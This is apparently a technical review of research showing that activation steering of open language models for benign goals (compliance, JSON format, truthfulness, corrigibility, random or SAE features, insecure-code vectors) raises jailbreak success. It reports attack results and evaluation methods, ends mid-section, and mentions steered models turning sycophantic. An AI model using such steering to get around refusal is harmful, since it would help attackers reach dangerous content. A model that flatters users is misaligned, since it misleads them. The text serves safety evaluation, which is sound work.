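Xiong and colleagues then gave each model HarmBench's 400 harmful requests, first as written and then through CoP, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request based on the model's replies. HarmBench's classifier scored the answers.

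| Attack success rate (HarmBench) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, no steering | 0% | 2% | 3.3% |
| Direct requests, compliance vector | 16% | 38.5% | 25.5% |
| Direct requests, JSON vector | 11.5% | 20% | 15.5% |
| CoP, no steering | 77% | 71% | 71% |
| CoP, compliance vector | 94.3% | 81.3% | 93.5% |
| CoP, JSON vector | 88.8% | 79.5% | 90.3% |

On direct requests, the compliance vector raised the number of harmful answers from Llama-3 from 8 to 154, and the JSON vector raised the number from Llama-2 from 0 to 46. The increases under CoP look smaller in percentage points only because the attack already worked on most requests. CoP failed on 92 of the 400 requests when Llama-2 was unsteered, and on 23 when the compliance vector was applied.

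Two other automated attacks, PAIR and TAP, also succeeded more often on Llama-2 when it was steered. PAIR's success rate rose from 10% to 20% with the compliance vector and to 14% with the JSON vector. TAP's rose from 20% to 34% with the compliance vector and to 26% with the JSON vector. But these tests used only 50 requests, so the JSON vector's effect under PAIR is just two extra harmful answers, which would be weak evidence on its own.

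The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact figures. A further experiment on Llama-3 in the same paper gives 36% instead of 38.5% for direct requests with the compliance vector, and 93% instead of 81% under CoP. The choice of judge matters even more. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, unsteered Llama-3 refused 25% of the time according to a small classifier that detects rejections, but 86% according to a larger model trained for the benchmark. The compliance vector cut both rates by more than half, to 11% and 30%.

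A compliance vector is meant to suppress refusal, but Xiong and colleagues point out that developers want fewer refusals of harmless requests only, and that the vector also suppresses refusals of harmful ones. For Llama-3, steering clearly did more harm than good. The model refused only 2 in 100 harmless instructions before steering, so there was little room for improvement, and with steering it answered more than a third of the harmful ones.

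The JSON vector provides the stronger evidence, because none of its data concerns refusing or complying. It still raised the attack success rate on all three models, by 11.5 to 18 points on direct requests. The effect was smaller on SorryBench with the larger judge, where JSON steering lowered refusals by three to five points. The experiment also compares steered models with unsteered ones, not with models prompted to answer in JSON, so some of the effect could come from the JSON format itself rather than from steering.

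### What changes at the start of the reply

Why would a formatting vector affect safety? Xiong and colleagues suspected that steering displaces the stock openings on which refusal depends. To test this they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If the original model gives the next token t a probability p(t) and the steered model gives it q(t), the divergence at that position is

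D = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the models agree exactly.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the original model starts its reply with "I" (as in "I cannot") 90% of the time and the steered model does so 40% of the time. If all other tokens are grouped together, the KL divergence between the two models is D = 0.9·log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.6) ≈ 0.55. If later in the reply the two models give some token probabilities of 90% and 88%, D at that position is only about 0.002.

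To compare the original and steered models on the same harmful text, Xiong and colleagues had a third model, Mistral-7B, respond to the HarmBench requests and kept the 125 responses that the classifier labeled harmful. At each position in a response, they gave both models the request and the response up to that point, then compared the models' next-token predictions. They did the same with harmless Alpaca replies.

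The divergence was largest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly levelled off. This held for both vectors in both Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. It fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply, which leaves steering little to change later.

KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed but not in which direction. The sample replies show the direction. Where the original models began with a refusal, the steered models began on a positive note or with the start of a JSON structure. A reply that opens with a curly bracket has already skipped "I cannot", regardless of how the model represents the request internally. This helps explain the JSON result, since a format vector can get past refusal just by competing for the same few opening tokens.

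### Harmful requests that look harmless inside the model

Xiong and colleagues also looked for changes in the model's activations before the reply starts. In an unsteered model, a linear classifier can use activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones with high accuracy across layers. If steering moves the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, later layers may process the harmful requests as harmless.

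To see the movement, they used t-SNE, which reduces each activation from several thousand numbers to two for plotting. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, they drew a line between the harmful and harmless requests, then plotted the harmful requests again with steering on. The compliance vector put 60.8% of them on the harmless side, and the JSON vector put 58.2% there.

These percentages deserve less weight than the token-level result. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together but distorts distances, so a line drawn across the plot may not match any boundary the model uses, and Xiong and colleagues call it only an illustration. The two vectors also moved nearly the same share of requests across the line, yet on Llama-3 the compliance vector produced almost twice as many harmful answers as the JSON vector, so crossing the line evidently doesn't determine what the model will do. Still, the plots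 make it plausible that both vectors affect how the model interprets a request as well as how it words its reply.

### Truthfulness, corrigibility and other goals

The first version of the paper covered only compliance and format. In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Xiong and colleagues added vectors for truthfulness and reasoning. They also softened the abstract's claim that benign steering "systematically" erodes the safety margin, writing instead that it "can erode" that margin. The softer wording suits the evidence better because the JSON effect varies so much between tests.

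Independent work on truthfulness shows that the damage can depend strongly on steering strength. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found a direction in Llama-3-8B associated with false answers and steered the model away from it. They measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and attack success on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongREJECT.

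| Steering strength towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Up to a strength of 2, steering had little effect on refusal or accuracy. At 3, the first setting with a substantial gain in accuracy, the model answered more than a quarter of the AdvBench requests and two-fifths of those in StrongREJECT. A developer who tuned this vector for accuracy alone would choose 5, the most dangerous setting in the table. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same trade-off with two published truthfulness methods, ITI and TruthX. They trace it to attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention) that contribute to both false answers and refusals.

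Steering towards a trait that safety researchers want can also weaken refusal. One such trait is corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B with a corrigibility vector that they had not yet tried to repair, and the attack success rate on 320 direct HarmBench requests rose from 28.7% to 45.0%. They counted every reply other than a refusal as a success, so both figures probably overstate how often the model gave usable harmful answers. The rate may have risen because a model that defers more to people in general also defers more to people with bad intentions.

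*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports a broader test of three models steered with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The models received JailbreakBench requests in seven forms, one direct and six wrapped in different jailbreaks, and the StrongREJECT judge scored their responses. The table gives the average over all vectors and forms, and the worst combination.

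| Model | Average, no steering | Average, steered | Worst case, no steering | Worst case, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 20.6% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 51.2% |

The unsteered models differ greatly in how well they resist, but steering weakened each of them by 10 to 18 points on average. Llama-3.1-8B, the best-defended model, did worse in its worst case after steering than unsteered Qwen2.5-7B did in its own. Good safety training evidently didn't protect it from the side effects of a steering vector. However, developers are unlikely to steer a product toward power-seeking. Li and Kasneci chose these three traits because steering changes them reliably, and other traits may do less damage.

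### Random directions and ordinary features

Many different vectors weaken refusal, so a vector's purpose may hardly matter. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by steering models in random directions, which were not chosen to represent any concept. Without steering, every model refused all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, the test set. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged the replies and counted incoherent or repetitive ones as safe. People checked 100 replies that it had labelled harmful and agreed with 94 of the labels.

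*The Rogue Scalpel* tested 1,000 random steering vectors on every request for each of several models. On average, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 1% to 13%, depending on the model. Llama complied most often with requests involving fraud, at 13%, and only 0.1% of the time with requests involving sexual content or economic harm.

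The random vectors were not small. On Llama, each was three-quarters as long as a typical activation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given activation, so Pythagoras gives the length of the sum:

√(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25

The push therefore lengthened the activation by about a quarter and turned it by roughly 37 degrees, but Llama's general-knowledge score on MMLU fell by less than one percentage point. Korznikov and colleagues chose the strength because it had so little effect on that score. The model kept its knowledge but lost some of its refusals, which suggests that refusal is more fragile than knowledge.

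A follow-up experiment replaced the random vectors with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer might use these features for steering because each has a readable label. Harmful answers again averaged 4.6%. Across 100 requests, 817 of the 1,000 features broke at least one refusal, and the most potent broke 35. The 4.6% average means that a typical feature broke only a few, so the 817 shows how widespread the problem is but not how severe.

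The features may be riskier than the equal averages suggest, because Korznikov and colleagues applied them at a later layer than the random vectors, and steering generally did less harm in later layers. When they tested both on a single request at the same layer and strength, the features produced harmful answers one to four percentage points more often.

Some of the most harmful features had innocuous labels, such as modal verbs, offering a list of options and brand identity. A feature that made the model comply with one harmful request usually didn't make it comply with others, even within the same category of harm, so a developer can't show that a feature is safe by testing it on a few harmful requests. Alignment with the refusal direction didn't explain the effect either, since the most harmful features were nearly perpendicular to it.

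Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with the brand-identity feature through the public interface of Goodfire, an interpretability company, at its default settings. The model's reply to a request for a scam email began with a disclaimer that it wouldn't actually write one, but then included the email. Other replies presented the harmful content as fiction or a thought experiment. This is the most realistic test in the study, but also the most selective, because they chose a feature they already knew strongly weakened refusal and show replies to only a few requests.

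A rate of 4.6% is far below the rate the compliance vector produced in Llama-3, and a randomly chosen feature is unlikely to work as a jailbreak for one user with one request. The risk looks greater when a company turns on a feature across millions of conversations, because people can then try many harmful requests. Combined vectors can also weaken refusal much more than single ones. In one test, they raised harmful compliance to about four times the rate of random steering on average.

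### A vector from a model trained on insecure code

The vectors discussed so far weaken refusal as a side effect of steering for something neutral or desirable. A developer might also take a vector from a finetuned model to get the effect of the training without changing any weights, which is risky if the training was flawed. Finetuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

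*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering vector can produce this effect. The researchers finetuned six models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, derived a vector from the resulting shift in each model's activations, and added it to the original model. They then gave the original, finetuned and steered versions 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 300 from HEx-PHI. A reply counted only if GPT-4o-mini judged it harmful and coherent. Each cell below gives the rate of such replies on StrongREJECT, then on HEx-PHI.

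| Model | Original | Finetuned on insecure code | Original plus steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% / 0.3% | 11.5% / 21.7% | 18.2% / 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% / 0% | 13.4% / 26.3% | 19.8% / 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% / 0% | 19.8% / 28.7% | 23.3% / 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (coding version) | 1.6% / 4.3% | 21.7% / 32.7% | 57.5% / 62.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% / 2.7% | 1.9% / 6.7% | 11.2% / 15.3% |
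| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% / 4.3% | 0.6% / 8.0% | 20.5% / 34.0% |

In every case, the steered model gave more harmful answers than the finetuned model its vector came from. One likely reason is that Cao and colleagues added the vector at several times its original size. The steered models' harmful answers also contained less stray programming material, so they read more like ordinary replies to the question.

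A control experiment on Qwen3.5-27B shows that the content of the training mattered. Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure with secure code, and steering with that vector produced no harmful answers on either test set. Nearly all the replies were coherent, so the model had not broken down. The model finetuned on secure code did give harmful answers, though, at rates of 9.9% and 15.0%, so the vector evidently doesn't capture everything that finetuning does. Vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate of harmful answers.

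The title somewhat overstates the results. Earlier research on emergent misalignment relied mainly on open-ended questions, and a misaligned model might answer these with hostile views while still refusing plainly harmful requests. Cao and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, so their finding is closer to a broad jailbreak than to emergent misalignment. They also say that steering is not inherently unsafe, and their control supports this, since steering with a secure-code vector did no harm. Korznikov and colleagues found that a random vector does some harm, but the two results are compatible because the models, strengths and layers all differed.

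### Larger models and realistic strengths

The three main models that Xiong and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to commercial products. To address this, they tried the compliance vector on two more models with 50 HarmBench requests each. On GPT-OSS-20B, the number of direct requests that succeeded rose from zero to three, and CoP's success rate rose from 62% to 84%. On a version of Llama-3-8B hardened against jailbreaks, direct successes rose from zero to one, and CoP's rate rose from 52% to 70%. Hardening and newer training evidently limit the damage on direct requests. The increases under CoP are large, though with 50 requests chance could account for part of them.

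Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering could break refusal in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues included the recent Qwen3.5-27B in their tests, but they used vectors from harmful training, so their results are weak evidence of how a JSON vector would affect that model. All the models in these studies have open weights, and none ran behind the input and output filters that a company might add. The studies show that benign steering can weaken a model's own refusals, but they give only a rough idea of its effect on a large commercial system.

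The choice of steering strength is a more serious weakness of the compliance result. Xiong and colleagues tried several strengths on Llama-3 and chose about 1.3, where answers to harmless questions were as good as the unsteered model's. They also wanted a low refusal rate, but they measured it on 100 harmful SorryBench questions, so their procedure favoured strengths that suppress the refusals a careful developer would want to keep. They then used the same strength on every model. A developer who measured refusals of both harmless and harmful questions would probably have chosen a weaker setting and lost less safety.

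This criticism does not apply to the JSON vector, whose strength follows from a formula, or to the Goodfire test, which used the company's own defaults. Weaker steering reduces the damage but does not always remove it. When Li and Kasneci halved the strength on Qwen2.5-14B, steering still raised the success rate of a persona-based jailbreak by 17.5 points, down from 33.4.

Capability checks suggest that steering does not weaken refusal simply by damaging the model. The MMLU score stayed stable in *The Rogue Scalpel*, and Xiong and colleagues found no sign of a drop in quality that might alert a developer. They used GPT-4 to compare answers to 100 harmless Alpaca questions with those of a reference model. With the compliance vector, win rates rose from 2.5 to 2.8 on Llama-3 and by more on Llama-2 and Gemma, but all stayed below 5, so the rises mean little. Cao and colleagues did see models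 break down at high strengths, where the rate of harmful answers fell to zero because almost nothing the model wrote made sense. Harmful answers were most common at moderate strengths, where the model still worked well.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that developers should treat a steering vector like a software patch. They recommend testing the model with and without the vector, using both automated attacks and plain harmful requests, and repeating the tests whenever the vector, its strength or the steered layers change.

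## Why a steered model can pass safety tests and still be easier to jailbreak

Llama-3 answered more than a third of plain harmful requests when steered with Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector, so even a basic safety test would have exposed the problem. More careful steering can pass that test and still make a model easier to jailbreak. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) found cases of this in all four open models they steered to reduce false refusals.

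### Three checks on a steered model

Goyal and Daumé begin by measuring whether steering achieves its purpose, which here is to make the model answer harmless requests that sound harmful. They then check three things that steering should leave unchanged:

- general abilities, meaning fluency and scores on MMLU and GSM8K
- refusal of direct harmful requests
- refusal of the same requests when a jailbreak prompt comes first

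For the jailbreak check, Goyal and Daumé put each of 25 prompts from JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks found in the wild, in front of each of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 tests. The requests come from JailbreakBench and, despite its name, are plain requests without jailbreaks. Llama Guard 2 judged the replies. The safety score is 1 minus its harm score, so 0.97 means that roughly 3% of replies were harmful.

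Goyal and Daumé list 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Only two came with a check on closely related behaviour, and none with a check on that behaviour under attack. The list omits methods designed to block jailbreaks, such as AlphaSteer, which Sheng and colleagues tested against such attacks. The missing tests are mainly for steering with other purposes.

### Five steering methods

Four of the five methods add a fixed vector at one model layer and token position. Difference in means is the subtraction described earlier. A linear probe is a classifier that separates wanted from unwanted examples by their activations, and its weights serve as the vector. A supervised steering vector is trained with gradients to make the model more likely to produce the wanted replies. ReFT-r1 combines the last two.

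The wanted examples pair harmless requests, some alarmingly worded, with helpful answers. The unwanted examples pair alarmingly worded but harmless requests with refusals. In the "explicit control" version, Goyal and Daumé also add plainly harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the wanted examples, so the vector should reduce refusals only for harmless requests.

The fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, has such a control built in. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, start from two differences in means. One vector, t, runs from harmless to harmful requests and stands for true refusal. The other, f, runs from harmless requests to harmless ones that sound harmful, and stands for false refusal. With t scaled to length one, they subtract from f some of the part that lies along t:

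f′ = f − λ(t·f)t

At λ = 1 the result is perpendicular to t. A smaller λ leaves some of the overlap in place and makes the model more willing to answer. The model then removes f′ from its activations. If u is f′ scaled to length one,

h′ = h − (u·h)u

Taking the dot product with t gives t·h′ = t·h − (u·h)(t·u). At λ = 1, t·u is zero, so the activation's component along the true-refusal direction does not change.

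Suppose, with invented numbers, that t = (1, 0), f = (3, 4) and a harmful request has the activation (5, 2). Full orthogonalisation turns f into (0, 4). Removing that direction changes the request's activation to (5, 0), so its refusal signal, the component along t, stays at 5. Removing the original f would change the activation to (2.24, −1.68), which reduces the refusal signal to less than half.

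The subtraction worked on direct requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the original f raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%, while removing the orthogonalised version raised it only to 3.1%. Removing the orthogonalised version still raised compliance with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, from 14.8% to 65.6%. Across five models, compliance with JailbreakBench's direct requests rose by at most two percentage points, but Wang, Hu and colleagues did not test jailbreak prompts.

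### Safe on direct requests, weaker under jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé found that partial orthogonalisation lowered every model's safety under jailbreaks by between 9 and 25 points. The table gives each model's unsteered score, followed by the range of changes across the five methods with explicit control. "Harmless requests answered" is measured on PHTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

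| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, direct requests | Safety, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 (+0.16 to +0.32) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 (+0.09 to +0.18) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

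On Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks succeeded about 45% of the time before steering and 64% to 75% after. (The paper's text gives this as a 35% to 55% drop in robustness, relative to the starting score.) Gemma is the clearest case of a misleading test, because all five methods made it slightly safer on direct requests but easier to jailbreak.

The increase in harmful replies under jailbreaks was smaller in percentage points on Llama-3.2-3B, but this model resisted jailbreaks far better to begin with, and its rate at least doubled, from 8% to between 16% and 23%. Testing with direct requests would also have caught part of the damage here. Linear probing, for instance, made the model eight points less safe both on direct requests and under jailbreaks.

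Steering mostly preserved general abilities, except that the supervised vector on Qwen cut MMLU from 62% to 33% and GSM8K from 19% to 2%. That vector also caused the smallest loss of safety under jailbreaks in the experiment, perhaps because the damaged model was less able to give harmful help.

Explicit control did little for most methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, difference in means lost 28 points under jailbreaks with or without it. This is unsurprising because the added examples contain no disguised requests and a fixed vector moves every request by the same amount. The supervised vector lost less with explicit control on all four models, including 19 points instead of 32 on Llama-3.1-8B. But it also achieved less, lowering that model's compliance on OR-Bench-Hard by 21 points instead of raising it by 32.

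The experiment used only 25 jailbreak prompts, so the size of the loss could change with a different selection, although there was a loss for every model and method. Goyal and Daumé also chose the steering strength by how well the model separated harmless requests from direct harmful ones, with no jailbreaks in the tuning data. Tuning on jailbreaks as well might have led to a safer setting.

### Disguised requests already look harmless

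To explain the loss, Goyal and Daumé compared activations at the last input token in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, plotting them along the two directions in which they vary most. Direct harmful requests were separate from harmless ones, but putting a jailbreak prompt in front moved them markedly towards the harmless group. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also acts on disguised harmful ones.

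Direct harmful requests have a large enough refusal margin that the model still refuses them after steering, but disguised requests do not. This accounts for the main result without assuming that steering damages the model's ability to recognise harm. It also suggests that better training examples may not be enough, because if two kinds of request have nearly the same activation at a layer, no vector added there can separate them.

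The plot is inconclusive, though, because it shows only two dimensions out of several thousand. Unsteered Qwen still gave safe replies to 60% of the jailbreaks, so its later layers must detect some difference that the plot doesn't show. Goyal and Daumé also don't test whether steering helps most on the jailbreaks that land closest to harmless requests, which would be stronger evidence.

A similar pattern appeared with steering against a kind of hallucination in which a model ignores the text it was given and answers from memory. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the share of answers that followed updated text from 35% to between 52% and 57%, and accuracy without any text changed by no more than six points. But when the text did not address the question, such as a sentence about the 1996 basketball champions for a question about 1994, accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%. This is weaker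 evidence of a hidden side effect, since a model that relies more on supplied text will naturally rely more on misleading text too, but it does show that the ordinary checks can miss a failure unrelated to refusal.

### A method that reports no loss of safety

Results from a gated method seem to contradict all this. Cao, Yang and Zhao, in *SCANS*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, report far fewer false refusals with almost no loss of safety. Their method first decides whether a request is harmful. It appends a compliant word such as "Sure" to the request and measures how the activation changes between the end of the request and the end of the added word. It then compares this change with the average change for known harmful requests, using cosine similarity. With s as the similarity and T as a threshold, the steered activation is

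h′ = h + αv if s ≥ T, and h′ = h − αv if s < T

where v is a refusal vector. The method thus pushes suspicious requests towards refusal and all others away from it.

The longer version of the paper, *SCANS* (2024), gives averages across two Llama-2 and two Vicuna models. False refusals fell from 32.5% to 7.8% on XSTest and from 28.1% to 1.8% on OKTest, a similar set. Refusal of harmful requests stayed at 99.2% on AdvBench and rose from 92.3% to 98.3% on the Malicious set. It fell from 96.4% to 92.9% on the harmful part of XSTest, the test where harmful and harmless requests look most alike. The longer version attributes this decline to mistakes by the classifier.

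Cao, Yang and Zhao tested only direct harmful requests, and no jailbreaks, in both versions of their paper, even though they cite an evaluation of 16 models in which those that refused too much also tended to resist jailbreaks better. Their results are compatible with those of Goyal and Daumé, who also saw little change on direct requests.

SCANS could do worse than an ungated vector under attack, because it steers the model towards compliance when a harmful request falls below its threshold, T. CAST leaves the model unsteered when it misses a request. SCANS is also sensitive to small changes in T. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, raising T from 0.75 to 0.80 cut refusal of XSTest's harmful requests from 93.5% to 71%, and lowering it to 0.70 raised false refusals from 9.2% to 33.2%. A jailbreak that reduced a harmful request's similarity score by a few hundredths might therefore be enough to switch the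 steering from refusal to compliance. Only a test with jailbreaks could show how often that happens.

### Side effects beyond refusal

Steering can also change behaviour that has little to do with refusal. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured such effects with 17 datasets covering harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty about facts, and moral and political judgement. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods, aiming at one area at a time, and scored the models on everything else. Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is

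E = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

taken over the datasets outside the target area. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling. If three scores changed by +10, −10 and 0 points, for example, the average change would be zero but E would be about 8.2.

Reasoning scores hardly moved, with entanglement below 2%, so a developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed the changes elsewhere. Social behaviour, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, changed most and worsened by 76% in the worst case. Steering against hallucination also shifted political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama.

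When Siu and colleagues used gated steering to stop Llama-3.1-8B from contradicting the text it had been given, the model became partially jailbroken, more openly biased and worse at moral questions. Gating evidently did not confine the effect to the intended behaviour. Their tests are broad, but they measure harmfulness with clearly harmful, undisguised requests, so they could still miss the losses that Goyal and Daumé found.

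### Testing at one fixed setting

A developer can also get a flattering result by choosing a different steering strength for each test. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, rule this out. They choose one strength for each method on separate calibration data and keep it for everything that follows, as a developer would have to do with a deployed model. Steering must then pass three gates:

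- The average probability of the wanted answer is at least 0.70 and has risen by at least 0.15, with limits on how much results vary and a minimum gain in accuracy.
- Accuracy on general benchmarks falls by no more than two percentage points.
- Under the most damaging change to the prompt, the wanted answer keeps at least 80% of its original probability.

For refusal, Ding and colleagues report results for eight combinations of model and method. All eight failed the first gate, four passed the second and only one passed the third. Using the worst case instead of the average makes a large difference. A probe-based vector on Llama-2-13B kept 97.6% of the wanted probability on average, but only 65.3% when the question was in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

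This last figure may exaggerate how fragile steering is. Under Base64, the probability of the right answer fell to about 0.5, which is chance for questions with two options, so the models may simply have been unable to read the question. The benchmark also uses only multiple-choice questions, so it measures whether the effect of steering survives a change of prompt and doesn't give an attack success rate. The same method of fixing the steering strength in advance and judging by the worst case would work equally well with real jailbreaks.

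### What a test must include to support a safety claim

At a minimum, a developer should test the model with and without the steering vector, both on plain harmful requests and under jailbreak attack, as Xiong and colleagues recommend. Every steered test should use the same vector, layer and strength as the deployed product. The report should also cover false refusals and general abilities.

Safety tests must run attacks while steering is on, so that the attacker can revise prompts based on the steered model's replies. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which proposes a steering defence, reports that some attacks optimised against the steered model succeeded, while fixed attacks almost never did.

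Jailbreaks used to tune the steering can't also be used to test it. *AdaSteer* (2025) tunes its steering on a small set of jailbreaks, keeps those prompts out of the test data and outperforms other defences against seven kinds of attack. Goyal and Daumé see such tuning as a natural remedy but warn that it may not work against new attacks. To check whether it does, a developer would have to leave whole types of attack out of the tuning, since two different prompts can use the same trick.

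The method used to judge replies can affect the result of a jailbreak test more than the steering does. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) tested attacks written in languages with little training data. The average attack success rate was 96.0% when they searched the replies for stock English refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model judged them. The phrase search misses refusals written in other languages. Cao, Yang and Zhao also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Three people checked their results, but only on ordinary requests, so the method could still fail badly in a jailbreak test.

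Tests should also allow the same number of attempts against both models. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks, and that repeated sampling could produce a harmful answer after an initial refusal. If an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If steering doubles the rate to 10%, that chance rises to 65%. A five-point difference on one attempt can therefore become a 25-point difference over ten. The developer should report this cumulative rate for each type of attack, since an attacker will use whichever one works best.

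## What decides whether a steering vector weakens or strengthens refusal

Testing every steering vector against jailbreaks is slow, so developers want to know in advance which ones are dangerous. Based on the refusal-margin model, they can quickly check whether a vector points with or against the refusal direction. Li and colleagues found that this overlap predicts the effect of steering very well, but that removing the overlap fixes only a small part of the problem.

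### Nine traits in six models

Li and colleagues built vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination, survival instinct and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They steered Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B and 32B) at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, where a negative strength steers away from the trait. They gave each model JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests as written, with prefix injection, and with refusal suppression, which tells the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal.

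Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. Most changes were below 15 points on plain requests, but under the jailbreaks some traits often raised the rate by more than 30. Reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect.

A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of its vector's effect. The sycophancy and openness vectors made harmful answers more likely, as one might expect of a more agreeable model, but so did the self-awareness vector. The vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AIs made harmful answers less likely, though neither is a trait anyone would choose to add for safety. Steering mostly had little effect on general knowledge, apart from an unexplained rise of up to 12 points in Qwen 7B's MMLU score and a drop of up to 8.5 points in Llama's.

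### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure of overlap between a steering vector v and the refusal direction r is their cosine similarity:

cos(v, r) = (v·r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. In the refusal-margin model, steering changes the margin by α(w·v). If w has length one, this equals

α ‖v‖ cos(v, w)

At strength 1, for instance, a vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.3 lowers every request's margin by 3, and one with a cosine of 0.1 raises it by 1. Among vectors of equal length, the effect should therefore depend only on the cosine.

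To test this, Li and colleagues found each model's refusal direction with the method of Arditi and colleagues. They then reduced each steering vector's effect on safety to one number:

slope = (attack success at 1.5 − attack success at −1.5) / 3

If attacks succeeded 50% of the time at strength 1.5 and 20% at −1.5, the slope would be 10 points per unit of strength. For each model, they fitted a straight line to the nine slopes and nine cosines:

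slope = a + b·cos(v, r)

A negative b means vectors pointing towards refusal make attacks fail more often. R² is the share of the variation in slopes that the line accounts for. Each cell below gives b, then R².

| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −22 / 0.66 | +1 / 0.02 | −32 / 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −27 / 0.92 | −125 / 0.85 | −66 / 0.88 |
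| Qwen2.5-14B | −20 / 0.61 | −181 / 0.91 | −154 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −29 / 0.84 | −193 / 0.88 | −242 / 0.91 |
| Llama-2-7B | −18 / 0.90 | −37 / 0.87 | −54 / 0.94 |
| Gemma-7B | −52 / 0.85 | −82 / 0.87 | −39 / 0.64 |

Under prefix injection, which Li and colleagues treat as the main test, overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. A b of −193 means that when the cosine is 0.1 higher, the slope is about 19 points lower. Qwen 3B showed no relation, but only under this attack, where steering changed its attack success rate by just 1.4 points on average, leaving little variation to explain. These results are strong, but each line is fitted to only nine vectors.

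Among the Qwen models, b gets steeper with size under both jailbreaks but not on plain requests. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. Vector length may also contribute, because the cosine ignores it. Li and Kasneci trained with half the usual strength on Qwen2.5-14B because its activations are larger at the layer they steered, the same layer Li and colleagues used. Larger activations tend to produce longer difference vectors, so the same nominal strength may have been a bigger push.

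The protective vectors also made models refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the false refusal rate rose sharply as Li and colleagues steered towards opposition to LGBTQ rights and fell as they steered towards self-awareness. A vector that happens to strengthen refusal therefore has much the same drawback as an always-on refusal vector.

### Removing the overlap

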